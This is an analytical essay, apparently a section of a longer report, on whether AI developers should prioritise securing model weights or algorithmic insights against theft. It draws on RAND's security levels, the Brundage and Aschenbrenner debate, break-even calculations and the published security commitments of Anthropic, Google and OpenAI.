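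| People | The Chinese tea makers whom Fortune brought to India | Tea making changed slowly, whereas some of what an AI researcher knows about a former employer's methods may be out of date within months. |

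## Which AI assets to protect first

A model's weights take up far more space than the ideas behind them, which makes them easier to guard. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, estimates that a frontier model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the secrets worth stealing each month take up 1 kilobyte, about 170 words. Dean called the difference "around a million times", but these figures give a ratio of two billion.

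An employee can memorise 170 words and repeat them to a friend, but writing out a trillion weights by hand, at one a second, would take about 32,000 years. A thief therefore has to move the file electronically, and a data centre can limit and monitor what leaves it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing the weights weakens the protection their size gives.

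Premise 5 holds that developers should protect weights first. Whether it is right depends on how much harm a theft would do and on how well protection works for its cost:

priority = harm from the theft × reduction in its probability ÷ cost of the protection

Suppose the theft of a recipe would do twice as much harm as the theft of weights, but a given budget could lower the chance of losing the weights by 30 percentage points and the chance of losing the recipe by only 10. Spending the budget on the weights would reduce expected harm by 1 × 30 = 30 units, compared with 2 × 10 = 20 for the recipe. The developer should therefore protect the weights first, even though losing the recipe would do more harm.

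### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists often describe protection by the attacker it can stop. In 2024, RAND defined five such levels for protecting model weights. The table lists them alongside the resources each class of attacker can devote to one operation, as given in Dean's summary of RAND's scheme.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
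| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about 10 specialists |
| 4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

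None of RAND's security levels guarantees protection. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop most of the attacks its level covers, while RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim this of a level 5 system. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined operation by the most capable states. If the second group is right, spending on level 5 would be largely wasted, whichever asset it protected.

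Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their security levels for insights on those for weights, using the same five classes of attacker, but they do not rank the two assets. A company can choose a different level for each. Their example is level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which might suit a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights.

### Centralised weights and compartmentalised insights

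A company can limit its weights to a few places. At level 2 of RAND's scheme, it keeps them on servers and off employees' laptops. At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and at level 4 the hardware limits how fast data can leave. At level 5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND thought those copies needed further research, because a model that answers the public has to be online.

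Most employees lose little under these rules because they need the model's answers, not its weights. The experts still disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company worked with the weights in late 2024.

Insights are too scattered to store in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 kinds of attack on them, several of which even amateurs could carry out because they depend more on people's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the secrets so that each person knows only some of them. At level 2, staff informally share secrets only with the teams that need them. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people. At level 4, encryption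 separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one cannot read the files of another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

The more people have privileged access, the more likely it is that at least one of them is a spy. Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of employees with such access secretly pass information to a rival state, a rate Dean considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project. As a rough calculation, if each person independently has that chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy among *n* people is 1 − 0.995^*n*. This is 99 per cent for 1,000 people, 63 per cent for 200 and 14 per cent for 30. The true risk for a small group is probably higher, because an intelligence service would concentrate on it. But a spy in one compartment would learn less than a spy in an open laboratory.

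Dean expected weights to become secure sooner than insights. In the scenario, the leading American company reaches level 3 for weights in 2026, then level 5 after about a year of urgent, government-backed work. Insights reach level 5 only in 2028, after the company cuts the number of people with privileged access from about 2,000 to about 100. The forecast for weights in 2026 has held up fairly well, since the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3.

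### What the top levels cost in daily work

The first two levels of protection for insights consist mostly of good practice that many companies already follow. Employees would notice level 3, because they may not use their own devices for AI research and the company monitors their behaviour for signs of theft.

At level 4 the company would also control part of its employees' private lives. Employees would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit their publications for review. They could work remotely only from approved places, and the company would screen them when they left a secure office. It would also ban wireless internet in secure buildings and AI coding assistants that run outside them.

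Level 5 rules out remote work on insights and may include living quarters on site. It also requires people to have security clearances or pass an equivalent check, and each compartment to have separate suppliers. The company follows these rules even when breaking them would be the quickest way to repair a failed system.

Protecting weights at the top levels is expensive too, because it requires special hardware, guards and supervision of everyone who goes near the machines. But much of that burden falls on the data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict more sharply with productivity, because a company has to restrict what its people say and whom they meet. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, which compartments prevent.

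Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that most experts from the intelligence world considered measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The two sides generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be costly. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justify the disruption, which no general scheme can settle.

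### Brundage's case for putting weights first

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the industry should concentrate on protecting weights. By "security doomer", Brundage means someone who thinks companies cannot protect AI from sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. Brundage largely agrees with the doomers about insights, which a person can remember and pass on in a sentence or two, and suspects that most of them are not worth what it would take to protect them.

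Brundage argues that insights become valuable only when someone uses them on chips, either to produce better weights or to get more out of existing ones. Governments can control chips better than they can control conversation, and most chips run finished models instead of training new ones. Brundage therefore concludes that, in the end, it matters most who has the best weights.

Brundage also thinks weights are unusually defensible. Much of the internet's security depends on secret cryptographic keys held by a few organisations, and billions of people benefit from those keys without having access to them. A company could likewise let customers and its own researchers use a model while the weights stay in a data centre, and require several people to approve any transfer. Governments could lower the cost by paying for shared research, especially on confidential computing, which protects data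 inside a chip while the chip processes it.

Brundage's case for protecting weights before insights is convincing on feasibility but weaker on value. A rival laboratory with plenty of chips can use stolen insights to train good weights of its own, even if the victim's weights are well guarded. Brundage's answer depends on controlling chips, but Chinese companies already have a great many. The distinction between weights and insights also matters less when the insights improve how a model runs, because a thief can apply them to a freely available model. Brundage accepts that some insights deserve protection for a time, but argues that protecting them should not be the industry's main joint project.

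### Aschenbrenner's case for algorithmic secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stressed protecting algorithmic secrets more than almost anyone else. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that companies need the highest security for these secrets "years before" they need it for weights.

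He reasoned that GPT-4's weights were of little use to China without the training recipe, and that better models would soon replace GPT-4. But in his view, researchers were already discovering the methods that would produce AGI, and a thief who learned those methods in 2024 could still use them years later. He expected the secrets to be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in the size of its chip cluster. He also predicted that, without better security, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

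Aschenbrenner's greatest long-term worry was the theft of the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use it to start a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. He wanted work on protecting weights to start at once, since secure data centres take years to design and build. His view is therefore closer to Brundage's than the usual summary suggests. Both wanted immediate investment in securing weights, but Aschenbrenner thought companies could and should protect their methods too.

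He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor them. The comparison with trading is helpful but imperfect, because rivals rarely see a trading firm's methods at work, whereas an AI company sells a product that reveals some of what its methods can do.

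The claim about a tenfold larger cluster depends on a long lead. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 27 months, and an eight-month lead gives only a twofold advantage. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead in methods if they kept their secrets, but the gap between the best closed models and the best free ones has been a matter of months.

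The two-year period in his forecast ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the companies can say whether he was right. He named reinforcement learning as one source of the coming breakthroughs, and DeepSeek soon used it to build a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model. The kind of knowledge he wanted to protect did spread quickly, but no one has shown that theft was the cause. Even perfect secrecy gains little time if capable rivals can find a method themselves within months.

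Aschenbrenner's argument about timing is now a stronger case for protecting weights than it was in 2024, because the models speeding up Anthropic's research are much closer to the kind whose theft he feared most. Dubach judges in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have meanwhile departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

### When heavy security is a poor bargain

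Sceptics object that strict security can hurt a company more than a theft would. As Brundage explains their view, no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company that slowed its research by half would fall behind, and its best researchers might leave for a rival with fewer rules. Many of these researchers are not American citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone could remove people the company's lead depends on.

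Aschenbrenner replies that doing research at 90 per cent speed is better than letting a rival have everything. He adds that each company resists a 10 per cent slowdown because it fears its domestic competitors, although the country would gain if every company accepted it.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose a theft would wipe out a developer's whole lead of L months, and security slows its research by a share *s*. Over a year, the developer loses 12*s* months of progress to the slowdown. If security lowers the yearly chance of theft by *p*, it prevents an average loss of *p*L months. Security is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 12*s*/L. The table gives the break-even values.

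| Developer's lead | Security slows research by 10% | Security slows research by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| 6 months | 20 percentage points | 100 percentage points |
| 3 months | 40 percentage points | Never worth it |

Aschenbrenner is clearly right if the lead is a year, the slowdown is mild and theft is at all likely, but the sceptics are right if the lead is three months and the slowdown is severe, even if theft is certain. The calculation also favours protecting weights over insights, because securing weights interferes less with research and so has a smaller *s*. But it counts only the race between developers and leaves out attacks that a stolen model might make possible. Preventing those attacks could justify security that does nothing for the company's competitive position.

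Other sceptics value openness. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every leading developer of language models has since built on it. If Google had kept it secret, outsiders would have had less to improve and examine for faults. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is "highly contested" whether sharing general improvements does more good than restricting them, and they think the answer may change as AI becomes more capable. RAND notes that guarding individual copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them.

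This is a good argument for publishing some models and methods, but not for leaving the rest unguarded. When a developer publishes a model, everyone gets it and defenders know what attackers can use. When a model is stolen, the thief may be the only outsider who has it, and others may not know that the thief has it. Ord's argument that longer reasoning raises the cost of using stolen weights also partly supports the sceptics, though it applies mainly to thieves who want to run a model at scale.

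### What the leading companies promise

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published safety policies that cover security, and their firmest commitments concern weights. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), introduced in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists preventing the theft of weights as one of the package's two aims. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that models with certain more dangerous abilities would probably need security at about RAND's level 4. Anthropic recommends this level for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone.

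That is weaker than Anthropic's original promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The recommendation could soon apply to Anthropic's models. One condition is that AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was a 1.9-fold increase.

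Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals. By July 2027 it wants to complete most of a long list of improvements that would make its weights and training harder to compromise. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built small prototypes to test how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to start running inference for some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the original project also included matching physical security, which the company largely postponed in favour of other work. Measurements from the prototypes could replace some of the guesswork in the dispute between RAND's experts.

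Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines its security measures as protection against the theft or unauthorised modification of weights. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, reports that Google raised its standard for models with dangerous uses to "Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that an earlier version reserved level 4, the highest on Google's own scale, for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

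Google may accept less than the recommended level of security if its protection at least matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes sense for a single company, because a thief who can steal an equally good model elsewhere gains little by stealing Google's. But if every company followed it, all of them could stay at the same low level.

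OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets laws in California and the European Union. The framework includes weights, training data and customer data among the company's critical assets. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by several people. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Those safeguards cover more than theft, but the pause shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay to strengthen them.

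The companies promise less about protecting insights than about protecting weights. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, which could expose employees taking methods as well as those taking weights. The companies probably promise less about insights because these policies deal with catastrophic harm, which a stolen model can cause more directly than a stolen method. Companies also have a commercial reason to guard their methods even if they make no public promise to do so.

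*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should instead begin with the most advanced models they use internally, because security for these models lags furthest behind their capabilities. This fits Banerjee's argument that unreleased models are the most valuable to steal. Google says it manages risk throughout development, but its formal assessment of a new model's dangerous abilities only has to take place before the first release outside the company. By then, Google's staff may have been using the model for months.

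### Three thieves

Which assets to protect first depends on who the thief is. The table compares a rival laboratory that has 100,000 chips, a state that has 250 and a criminal group that rents 16. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of what a given number of chips can run or train.

| Thief | With stolen weights | With a stolen recipe | Gains most from | Protection this favours |
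|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | One better model, almost at once | A similar model within months, and improvements to later ones | The recipe | Compartments for insights, as well as secure weights |
| State with few chips | About 95 agents | A final training run of 5.7 years | The weights | Weights at level 4 or 5 |
| Criminal group | About 6 agents | Little except something to sell | The weights | Weights at level 3 |

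The rival laboratory is the hardest case for premise 5. Suppose the recipe would improve three of the rival's models, while the weights would give it only one. The recipe is then worth about three times as much to the rival. If the same budget could lower either the chance of losing the weights by 30 percentage points or the chance of losing the recipe by 10, the two kinds of protection are equally good, since 1 × 30 = 3 × 10. If compartmentalizing the recipe lowered the chance of losing it by even slightly more than 10 points, the developer should protect the recipe first. Nobody has measured these reductions, so a developer has to rely on its security team's judgment.

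A state with few chips could do little with a stolen training recipe except trade it to a better-equipped ally or apply its post-training insights to a free model. With stolen weights, it could have dozens of AI agents working on espionage or weapons research within weeks. Such a state may also have skilled hackers. North Korea has very little AI computing power, yet a North Korean group is the main suspect in the WannaCry attack. Defenders can therefore use a likely thief's chip supply to decide which asset to protect first, but they also need to consider its hacking skill when deciding how strong the protection must be.

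The criminal group would also prefer the weights, but only if they were clearly better than a model it could download. It could use a few agents for fraud or extortion, or sell the file to someone with more chips. Level 3 should stop most such groups, so the leading companies are closer to adequate protection against them than against other thieves. A private rival laboratory without help from its government belongs to the same class of attacker, since RAND also puts industrial spies and disloyal employees at level 3.

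A developer usually has to prepare for several thieves at once. Suppose it fears the laboratory and the state equally, and either would do the same harm with stolen weights. With the reductions assumed above, protecting the weights prevents 30 units of harm from each thief, or 60 in total. Protecting the recipe still prevents only 30, all of it from the laboratory. The recipe would come first only if the developer thought the laboratory much more dangerous than the other thieves, or if it could keep the recipe secret far more effectively than experts now expect.
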